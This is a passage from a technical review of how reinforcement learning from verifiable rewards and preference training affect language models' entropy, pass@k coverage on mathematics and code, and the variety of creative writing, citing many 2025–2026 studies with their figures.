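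The constants *b* and *c* depend on the model and the training data. The curve implies a maximum accuracy of *b* − *c*, reached when entropy is zero. A fit to the first 36 steps of the Qwen runs predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of about one percentage point. Three algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues concluded that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when none is left, though they add that other models and training methods have shown different patterns.

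A close fit doesn't show that one causes the other, because both change during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) changed entropy directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems with many versions of GRPO.

| Change to GRPO | Final entropy per token | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
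|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Adjustable bonus that holds entropy near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Only tokens with positive or zero advantage | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Only tokens with negative or zero advantage | 0.884 | 42.7% |
| Upper clipping limit loosened from 20% to 28% | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Lower clipping limit loosened from 20% to 28% | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Lower clipping limit tightened from 20% to 12% | 0.047 | 42.2% |
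| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |

Final entropy differs between runs by a factor of 60 and accuracy by about three points, with no clear relation between the two. The run that kept its entropy was at least as accurate as the one that lost it. So a model can learn these tasks without losing entropy, and the curve probably describes what happens when nobody intervenes to preserve it.

Higher entropy isn't always better. Verma describes runs in which low entropy reflected useful sharpening, and another run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated.

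### Right and wrong examples

Jin and colleagues attribute the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. Reinforcing a sampled token takes probability from all the others, and the sampled token is usually one that was already probable. Penalizing a sampled token moves its probability to the others. The table supports this explanation, since final entropy was 0.015 after training on positive examples and 0.884 after training on negative ones.

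Positive and negative examples have different effects because a batch contains only a tiny fraction of the answers the policy could give. Averaged over every possible answer, making right answers more likely and making wrong answers less likely are the same change. Within a batch, positive examples concentrate probability on the correct answers that were sampled, while negative examples move probability from the sampled mistakes to all other answers, including correct ones that the policy didn't sample. Reusing a batch strengthens the effect, with final entropy falling from 0.118 with one update per batch to 0.018 with four.

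*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) seems to contradict this, since it reports that the reduction in entropy comes mainly from negative samples. But its evidence is that entropy falls faster within wrong answers, and updates on positive samples could still be causing that.

### Why clipping is lopsided

GRPO usually limits how far an update can change a token's probability, to a 20% relative increase for reinforced tokens and a 20% relative decrease for penalized ones. These limits mostly affect rare tokens. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by restricting how much reinforced rare tokens can gain, and the lower limit raises entropy by restricting how much penalized rare tokens can lose.

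Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this with random rewards in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. Such rewards favor no token on average, so any steady change in entropy must come from the algorithm. Entropy still fell in a broad range of model families. Some of the narrowing that people attribute to RLVR would therefore happen even if the reward carried no information. The direction of the effect depends on both the clipping and the fact that pretrained models put most of their probability on a few tokens.

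Jin and colleagues' runs fit this explanation, since loosening the upper limit raised entropy and loosening the lower limit reduced it slightly. DAPO uses the looser upper limit, called Clip-Higher.

But clipping isn't the main cause of the collapse, since entropy also fell a long way without it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, entropy collapsed just as fast with one update per batch, where clipping has no effect. That run lost more entropy than Jin and colleagues' run with one update per batch, possibly because its learning rate was nearly three times as high. Jin and colleagues also found that smaller sets of training problems led to lower entropy, and that sets of similar problems usually did too.

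Developers can also target the few tokens with the largest effect. In Cui and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) found a similar concentration in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Cui and colleagues' *Clip-Cov* method skips the updates for randomly chosen high-covariance tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 of all tokens. *KL-Cov* instead applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance.

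| Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

An ordinary entropy bonus was hard to tune because a weight of 0.001 had little effect and 0.01 made entropy explode. The gains from Clip-Cov may depend on the setup, since Jin and colleagues measured the same 45.0% with it as with plain GRPO. Verma found that Clip-Cov slows entropy collapse but does not always prevent it.

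### The same updates with a reward model

None of these formulas depends on where the advantage comes from. If PPO or GRPO trains on a reward model's scores, likely answers still get more reinforcement, noise still puts some answers ahead of others, and clipping still limits how much the probability of rare tokens can rise.

Graded scores keep shifting probability toward higher-scoring answers even when every answer is correct. Suppose a policy gives only two answers, A at 60% and B at 40%, both are correct, and a reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9. GRPO's advantages are then 0.82 and −1.22, and one expected update with η = 1 raises A from 60% to 80%. A natural gradient would not prevent this, because it preserves the proportions only between answers with equal advantages.

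Graded scores could also favor the rarer answer and raise entropy for a while, but typicality bias makes this less likely. If the reward includes a term α log π<sub>ref</sub>, that term's covariance with the log-probability at the start of training is α times the variance of the log-probability, which is positive unless all answers are equally likely. A reward for typical text therefore creates the positive covariance that lowers entropy, whereas a checker creates it only if the model's most likely answers tend to be right.

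The highest-scoring answer doesn't always gain probability fastest. An answer with a probability of 60% and an advantage of 0.23 gets a larger update than one with a probability of 5% and an advantage of 0.53, because probability times advantage is 0.138 for the first and 0.027 for the second. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes such a case, in which a common answer with a medium reward slows the growth of the best one.

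The KL penalty customary in RLHF works against this narrowing. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLHF with PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward. An answer therefore earns less reward as its probability rises above its starting level, which weakens the self-reinforcing loop. RLVR runs without a KL penalty lack this effect.

When GRPO uses a KL penalty, it puts the penalty directly in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that the resulting gradient matches, token by token, the gradient of the forward KL rather than that of the intended penalty, so two runs with the same β can have different targets.

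Most measurements use verifiable rewards and Qwen models, so the comparison with reward models relies largely on the mathematics. Some evidence comes from outside language, in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026), which adapts Clip-Cov to image generators trained on preferences. Controlling the policy's entropy didn't reliably keep the images varied, so the paper replaces the usual covariance with one based on how images look.

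### Token entropy and variety of ideas

The same problem arises with text. Suppose a model answers a math question by algebra half the time and by geometry half the time, with fixed wording for each. Its whole-answer entropy is 0.69, which averages only 0.0014 per token over 500 tokens. A model that always uses algebra but chooses between two equally likely phrasings in each of 50 places averages 0.07 per token, fifty times as much, even though it has only one method.

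A model with very low average entropy per token can also produce many different answers. Jin and colleagues' GRPO model had an entropy of 0.018 per token. Over a 1,000-token answer, this adds up to about 18, the entropy of an even choice among some 60 million texts. Most of these might differ only in wording. Across their runs, lower entropy went with less varied responses, but they measured variety by word sequences rather than meaning.

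Average entropy can also hide opposite changes among tokens. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) found that during one stage of training a model that reasons about images, average entropy fell while tokens with very high entropy became more frequent.

Uncertain tokens also do not reliably mark the points where a solution could take a different route. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) started alternative solutions from the most uncertain tokens and found that these tokens clustered in a short stretch of text. The method's pass rate was 12.0, and forcing the branches further apart raised it to as much as 15.3. Choosing branching points by the entropy of whole sentences worked better still, which suggests that much token-level uncertainty is about wording.

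*The Invisible Leash* (2025) uses 32 responses per question to measure the average entropy over tokens and the entropy of the final answers, which is calculated from how often each answer appears. Lochab and colleagues point out that token entropy can stay high while a model's responses collapse onto a few final solutions. Answer entropy also misses some variety, since an algebraic and a geometric proof of the same result count as one answer.

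## What verifiable rewards do to coverage in mathematics and code

A model whose answers have become less varied may still solve as many problems as before. Coverage, measured by pass@*k* at large *k*, tests this directly. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR lowers coverage and what a drop would mean.

### Ahead at one attempt, behind at many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave base models and their RLVR-trained versions up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. For mathematics they used 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models and an 8 billion parameter Llama model. Other developers had trained most of the RLVR-trained versions with GRPO on two sets of school problems, rewarding only correct answers.

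The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts, *k*, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern, though they compared the trained models with instruction-tuned models instead of base models.

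Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

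On new problems, most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, while coverage fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose three more points and coverage fell by more than four. In a comparison of six algorithms, coverage on new problems, measured by pass@256, ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three of the six finished slightly above the base model.

### How accuracy can rise while coverage falls

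Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% and lowers the rate on B to 0.01%.

| Attempts | Base, A | Base, B | Base, average | Trained, A | Trained, B | Trained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 80% | 0.01% | 40% |
| 16 | 81% | 28% | 55% | 100% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 2.5% | 51% |

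The trained model is far better on a single attempt, but it almost never solves problem B. It would probably solve B given 100,000 attempts, so whether a problem counts as solvable depends on the number of attempts allowed. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore interprets such a reversal as training moving probability between problems, rather than treating the base model's coverage as a ceiling.

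Real models do stop solving some problems like B after training. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After training, it solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of programming problems, another trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to the small number of answers that training samples for each problem. If a model answers a problem correctly 2% of the time, a group of eight answers has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one, while a group of 32 would have a 48% chance. Groups with no correct answer give GRPO no training signal, while updates for other problems keep changing the model. Yue and colleagues found that raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, but the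 base model still scored higher.

They also tested two simple remedies, and neither closed the gap. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's recovered only part of it, so training had done more than sharpen the same distribution. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The weak penalty evidently did not protect coverage, although in theory it should favor the filtered model.

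Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that RLVR adds no new reasoning and only makes existing solutions more frequent. They measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model and found that they were the kind the base model tends to write. But this test used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. The contrast with distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a stronger one's written reasoning, is better supported. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had clearly higher coverage than its base model at every *k*, so model size was not the limiting factor.

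### Did the base models just guess?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model given 1,024 attempts may guess the right one by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

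Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by reading the correct answers to the hardest problems that each model could solve, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the reversal also occurred in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test. Guessing therefore probably accounts for only part of the base models' lead in mathematics.

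### Which problems training gains and loses

An average could stay the same while a model learns to solve many problems and loses the ability to solve many others. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The training went through about 7,500 mathematics problems 20 times, with eight attempts at each.

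Their argument starts from how quickly pass@256 reaches its maximum. A problem with a success rate of *p* contributes

$$1 - (1-p)^{256}$$

For *p* = 1/8, pass@256 differs from 1 by about 10<sup>−15</sup>. Once the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, further training on it can hardly raise pass@256, but it still changes the model and can make other problems harder to solve. The paper calls this *overtraining*. The share of problems that the model solved in seven or eight of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% during the run, so a growing share of the training could add almost nothing to coverage. On two hard benchmarks, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth training passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

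They then compared the base model with the final trained model on 976 new problems, with 256 attempts at each. The base model solved 711. The trained model failed on 152 of these and solved 38 of the other 265. If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so chance does not explain the net loss of 114 problems.

The gains are less certain than the losses. Yuan and colleagues calculate that if a problem's success rate has not changed and the two models together solve it five times, all five successes will come from the later model by chance about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gained problems had that many successes, compared with 32 of the 152 lost problems. They conclude that RLVR expands what a model can solve and that overtraining hides the gain, but their evidence for the losses is much stronger than their evidence for the expansion.

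Yuan and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, in which they changed the training itself. When they updated the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256.

This happened even though the updates contained no correct answers. GRPO would have ignored groups with only wrong answers, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, which moves probability from the sampled mistakes to all other outputs. The model could already solve many of the problems with enough attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail eight attempts in a row 66% of the time, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve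 problems it previously could not, but it does show that the choice of problems affects whether RLVR reduces coverage.

Their method, Bayesian boundary gating, gives the most weight to problems with no successes and none to those the model solves at least half the time. The table compares it with a version of RLVR that gives correct answers 30% of their usual weight. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

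| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5%, 78.5% | 24.4%, 80.9% | 7.4%, 53.3% |
| 20 passes | 38.5%, 73.7% | 38.9%, 77.9% | 9.7%, 53.3% |
| Stopped after 5 passes | 36.3%, 77.4% | 36.0%, 79.4% | 9.1%, 53.3% |
| Bayesian boundary gating | 37.1%, 78.5% | 37.1%, 81.1% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

Most of the accuracy gain remained without any loss of coverage, and stopping early was enough to avoid much of the coverage loss. The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three problems. Each row also comes from a single run, with one model size and one training set.

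### Longer training, a different algorithm and a small model

If overtraining causes the loss, longer training should make it worse, as it did in both of these studies. But *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) cites ProRL, in which Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. Their training covered diverse domains, while Yue and colleagues used 2,000 problems and Yuan and colleagues about 7,500, all in mathematics. Repeating a small set of problems may therefore do more harm than training for many steps, though none of these experiments varied the two separately.

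Changing the algorithm can also preserve coverage. *Evolution strategies* randomly change a model's parameters, score each changed copy with the checker and move the model towards the changes that scored best. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared this method with GRPO, using the same kind of reward and about the same amount of computation. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested each on six benchmarks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, GRPO reduced the model's coverage at both 16 and 32 attempts to below its level before training.

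| Average over six benchmarks | Pass@1: start, GRPO, evolution | Pass@32: start, GRPO, evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0%, 42.9%, 41.5% | 80.2%, 79.9%, 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1%, 47.1%, 45.9% | 78.6%, 77.0%, 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1%, 61.0%, 59.6% | 83.0%, 81.5%, 83.1% |

Evolution strategies kept more coverage but gained less accuracy, and the largest model became slightly less accurate. Two of the benchmarks are multiple choice. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would find the right one within 32 attempts more than 99.9% of the time, and pass@32 mostly measures how much a model varies its guesses. When Ba and colleagues trained a fourth model on harder mathematics, GRPO raised average pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%, and evolution strategies raised it to 78.9%.

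In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), Bangera and Gupta found that coverage rose slightly, which runs against Yue and colleagues' result even though the title suggests agreement. They tested 13 stages of one RLVR run with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They measured pass@256 on 128 problems, so the increase is only three problems. The first stage they tested was already 200 steps into training, and there was little room for improvement. The safest reading is that coverage did not shrink in this run.

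"Not the mind" refers to a separate test, in which Bangera and Gupta planted arithmetic mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect them from the model's internal activity. For the main type of mistake, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another probe, trained to distinguish early from late stages of training, scored 0.93 at the final answer but little better than guessing during the reasoning. This suggests that training changed how the model produces answers more than how it represents arithmetic errors. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show whether a run with larger gains would change the reasoning too.

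### Where variety disappears within an answer

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 in several ways. Because a program can list every solution, *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) could measure exactly which ones a model stops finding. The paper grouped solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×", and called each group an entrance.

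| Training stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

The headline loss of 67% is the drop from step 50 to step 275 of the PPO run. The final model still found slightly more solutions than the base model, but the base model rarely wrote an answer in the required format, so its low figure is a poor measure of what it could solve. Training first widened the range of solutions and then narrowed it. Even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%. The final model could not solve another 33 problems that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each.

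To find where this happened, Zhou and Li took correct solutions from the program and measured how much less likely each token became during PPO training. The log-probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation, making each token about 90 times less likely. After that, it fell by only 0.28 per token, making each about a quarter less likely. The GRPO run showed the same imbalance.

At step 275, the model could often still finish solutions that it no longer started on its own. It had used 28 ways of starting a solution at step 50 that it never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When the researchers supplied the first number and operation, it completed 53% of these solutions correctly, compared with 48% at step 50. Asking the final model to use a different method hardly helped. Blending some of its later layers with their values from step 50 raised the share of solutions found from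 11.1% to 15.2% without lowering accuracy.

Longer mathematics problems showed a similar change at the start of the answer. In a word problem about how many cookies Henry baked last year, 10 of a base model's 59 correct solutions worked backwards from the final number of cookies. After RLVR, none of the 64 solutions did, and 53 set up the same equation. Averaged over six benchmarks, the share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 78% to 44%, while pass@64 stayed at about 76%.

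In longer answers, some of the loss occurs after the first calculation. When the trained model was given a first calculation that only the base model had used, it reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K but 71% on a harder set. The loss also depends on the starting model. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had already gone through supervised and preference training kept most of the variety in its first calculation during RLVR.

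A simulation shows that answers that become rare during training can stay rare. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, trained a simple policy with two equally rewarded groups of answers. In 92% of 900 runs, one group became so rare that a batch would contain fewer than one of its answers on average. Only 2.6% of those groups recovered within the next 200 updates, even though every run included a KL penalty.

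Answers also converge more on problems in the training set. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, counted three-token fragments of algebra or logic that appeared in at least half of the answers to a problem. After 200 steps they found 4,673 such fragments on training problems and 3,476 on new ones, although the counts had been nearly equal at step 50. Coverage can still fall less on training problems. In the run by Yue and colleagues, pass@256 fell by 2.9 points on training problems and 5.2 points on new ones, possibly because training kept the former solvable even as their solutions became more alike.

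### Different wording, same approach

Two solutions can share few words and still use the same idea. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or view it differently, for example through coordinates instead of pure geometry. Human annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs of solutions they compared. A GPT-5.2 judge matched the final human labels 85% of the time, so the researchers used it to sort larger sets of solutions.

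The usual measures of diversity could distinguish a set of solutions that used one approach from a set that used two, but they were much less reliable when both sets contained several approaches. Rewording alone could make two solutions that used the same approach look less similar than two that used different approaches.

Lee and colleagues then trained two Qwen models with GRPO and with DIVER-TD, a version of RLVR that also rewards differences in wording. They counted the different approaches among 16 correct solutions to each problem and measured pass@32 on a separate, harder benchmark.

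| Training | Approaches, 3B model | Pass@32, 3B model | Approaches, 7B model | Pass@32, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 60.3% | 1.96 | 66.5% |
| GRPO | 1.79 | 64.4% | 1.76 | 71.7% |
| DIVER-TD | 1.52 | 65.9% | 1.52 | 72.2% |

Both methods reduced the number of approaches while raising pass@32, so pass@*k* cannot be used to measure variety of approach. Rewarding differences in wording left even fewer approaches than plain GRPO did, and about 81% of the later gain in textual variety came from pairs of solutions with the same approach. The approach counts come from problems that every version of the smaller model solved at least 16 times, so they describe easy problems better than hard ones.

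Varied approaches are still useful. When Lee and colleagues compared equally large sets of solutions, those with more approaches were more likely to contain a correct answer and gave better results under majority voting. But rewarding variety directly failed. Approaches remained fairly varied by the ratings of the Qwen judge that supplied the reward, but the independent GPT judge identified fewer than after plain GRPO.

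### New proofs of old problems

In 2026, AI systems solved several long-open problems in mathematics, which shows that current systems can do more than repeat known solutions. We can't tell from these results how much RLVR contributed, because the systems also depend on scale, other kinds of training and long searches. A search that can check its own results needs only one success, so coverage matters more than accuracy on the first try.

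The proofs also don't contradict the idea that RLVR mainly makes existing possibilities more likely. Suppose a proof has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives each correct token a probability of 90%. It would write that exact proof about once in 10<sup>46</sup> attempts. If training raised each probability to 99.9%, it would succeed in 37% of attempts. Real proofs allow many wordings, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty, but small improvements at each step can still turn a practically impossible proof into a likely one. It therefore means little to say that the base model could already produce such a proof. To isolate what RLVR adds, researchers would have to run the same search with and without it.

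## What preference rewards do to creative writing and other open-ended answers

A model searching for a proof can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep one that works, but someone who asks a chatbot for a poem usually reads the first one and has no answer key to check it against. Variety in open-ended answers therefore matters mainly across people and occasions, and a user who gets a pleasant poem can't see that thousands of others got nearly the same one.

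### The first reports of mode collapse

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) drew attention to an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, that strongly favored 97 when asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The post's original title attributed this to RLHF, but its author later learned that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on sample answers that people had rated highly. This rules out reinforcement learning as the cause in this case, but not human preferences, since people's ratings still determined which answers the model learned from.

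A follow-up from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model didn't favor 97, and across several prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The post suggests that the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks, kept the RLHF model close to its starting point.

This test measured only next-token entropy, which can miss a loss of variety in ideas. One reader replied that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002. An earlier model, trained to write positive text, had produced stories that led to wedding parties in many different ways. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later found, in a controlled series of models, that SFT and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of token predictions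 and the variety of whole outputs.

### Supervised training and RLHF compared

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared the diversity of whole outputs from SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The models summarized Reddit posts and followed instructions. The RLHF models started from the SFT models and were trained using PPO with a KL penalty. The researchers sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs and measured how much the outputs differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted one another.

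With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF models did better than the SFT models, including on unfamiliar inputs such as news articles instead of Reddit posts. But the RLHF models' outputs for the same input were much less varied. By some measures, even their outputs for different inputs were more alike, which suggests that they write in a similar style whatever the request.

RLHF started from the SFT model, so the additional loss of diversity came from the reward stage. But good summaries of the same post should resemble each other, so RLHF may have reduced diversity partly by removing mistakes.

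Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, asked models questions with no wrong answers. In one task, 150 simulated people per model chose the color they associate with each of 199 words. When a real person answers twice, the two answers differ less than answers from two different people, because individuals have their own associations. Murthy and colleagues measured diversity by this gap. In five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the preference-trained model was generally less diverse than its counterpart, and no model came close to human diversity. In four of the five pairs the preferences came from AI judges, so the loss of diversity doesn't depend on human raters.

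### Sameness within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, such as a request for a motto for a social media page, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity between the answers' embeddings was above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

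By comparison, answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison makes almost any two relevant answers look alike. Using responses from 43 of the original models, they picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% or 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some sameness remains after this correction, but much less than the original comparison suggests.

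The objection is weaker for the study's main example. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the 43 models' metaphors compared time to, 90% of the metaphors mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. So the metaphors didn't form two groups, but a single idea was even more dominant than first reported. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a fair test needs human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

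Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reward models give similar scores to different but equally good answers. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores correlated much less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality than among all answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlations tend to fall when the range of quality is narrow, even if the scores are just as accurate.

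Neither study compares the same models before and after preference training. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) comes closer by comparing base and instruction-tuned models on stories that begin "Once upon a time". The instruction-tuned models' stories were far less varied in meaning, and larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Even when asked to brainstorm first, the instruction-tuned models wrote less varied stories than the base models.

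### What becomes uniform in a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one 32-billion-parameter OLMo model through its training stages. They cut off 3,353 human-written stories at four points and had the model continue each from there, five times per stage. The table gives the results for the stories from *The New Yorker*, which made up most of the set.

| Measure | Human | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
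|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes from sentence to sentence | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the sizes of topic shifts between sentences, divided by their mean. It is high when a story stays on one topic for a while and then changes abruptly, as human stories tend to. Topics in the trained models' stories shifted about as much per sentence on average, but the shifts were more even in size.

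The base model's style varied six times as much as the human writers' did, so much of the variation that SFT removed was excess. Part of the drop may also be due to a difference in prompts, since the base model received the bare story and the later versions received it inside a chat instruction. The change from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret. DPO reduced variation in style to well below the human level. It also caused most of the loss of variation among continuations of the same story, which was 83% of the base model's after SFT and around 40% after DPO. RLVR then changed little.

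Emotions also became milder. Conflict appeared in about 20% of human sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Neutral sentences made up 29% of human text, 13% of the base model's and 45% of the final model's. Li and colleagues say the final model is further from human writing than the base model on these measures, but their own figures contradict this. The base model's rate of conflict was 27 percentage points above the human rate, and the final model's was about 12 below it.

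The final model did lose responsiveness to the kind of story it was continuing. The human continuations in *The New Yorker* had 18 percentage points more conflict, surprise and curiosity than those from an amateur website. The model's continuations differed by at most 3 points across the three sources of stories. These measurements do not show whether readers would find the result worse.

Plot patterns may be especially hard to keep varied. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examined the emotional arcs and openings of stories. Both became less varied even under training methods designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary explanation is that training amplified preferences hidden in the data.

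Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four current models from different developers for 20,000 stories, with prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "keeper". Half the stories had a lighthouse. "Elias" appeared 900 times as often as in contemporary novels.

To find the source, Hamilton and Mimno searched the training data of Olmo 3, whose 7-billion-parameter Think model was one of the four. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining data. In the post-training data, at least one of them appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the source lies in the later stages, but not specifically in raters' taste. They counted only the preferred answer in each DPO pair, so their figures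 don't show whether lighthouse stories tended to be preferred over the alternatives.

In a larger study with 20 models and four languages, Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that the most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of a model's named characters. Two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time, about as often as if the model had used only 14 names equally. When the researchers banned each model's 20 most common names, the models concentrated on new ones instead, such as "Hemlock" for Gemma. With the ban, the share of English names that appear in a register of real names fell from 52% to 20%.

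### Default views and views on request

A model that gives a narrow range of answers by default may still be able to produce others. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when they asked for an unclichéd metaphor, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

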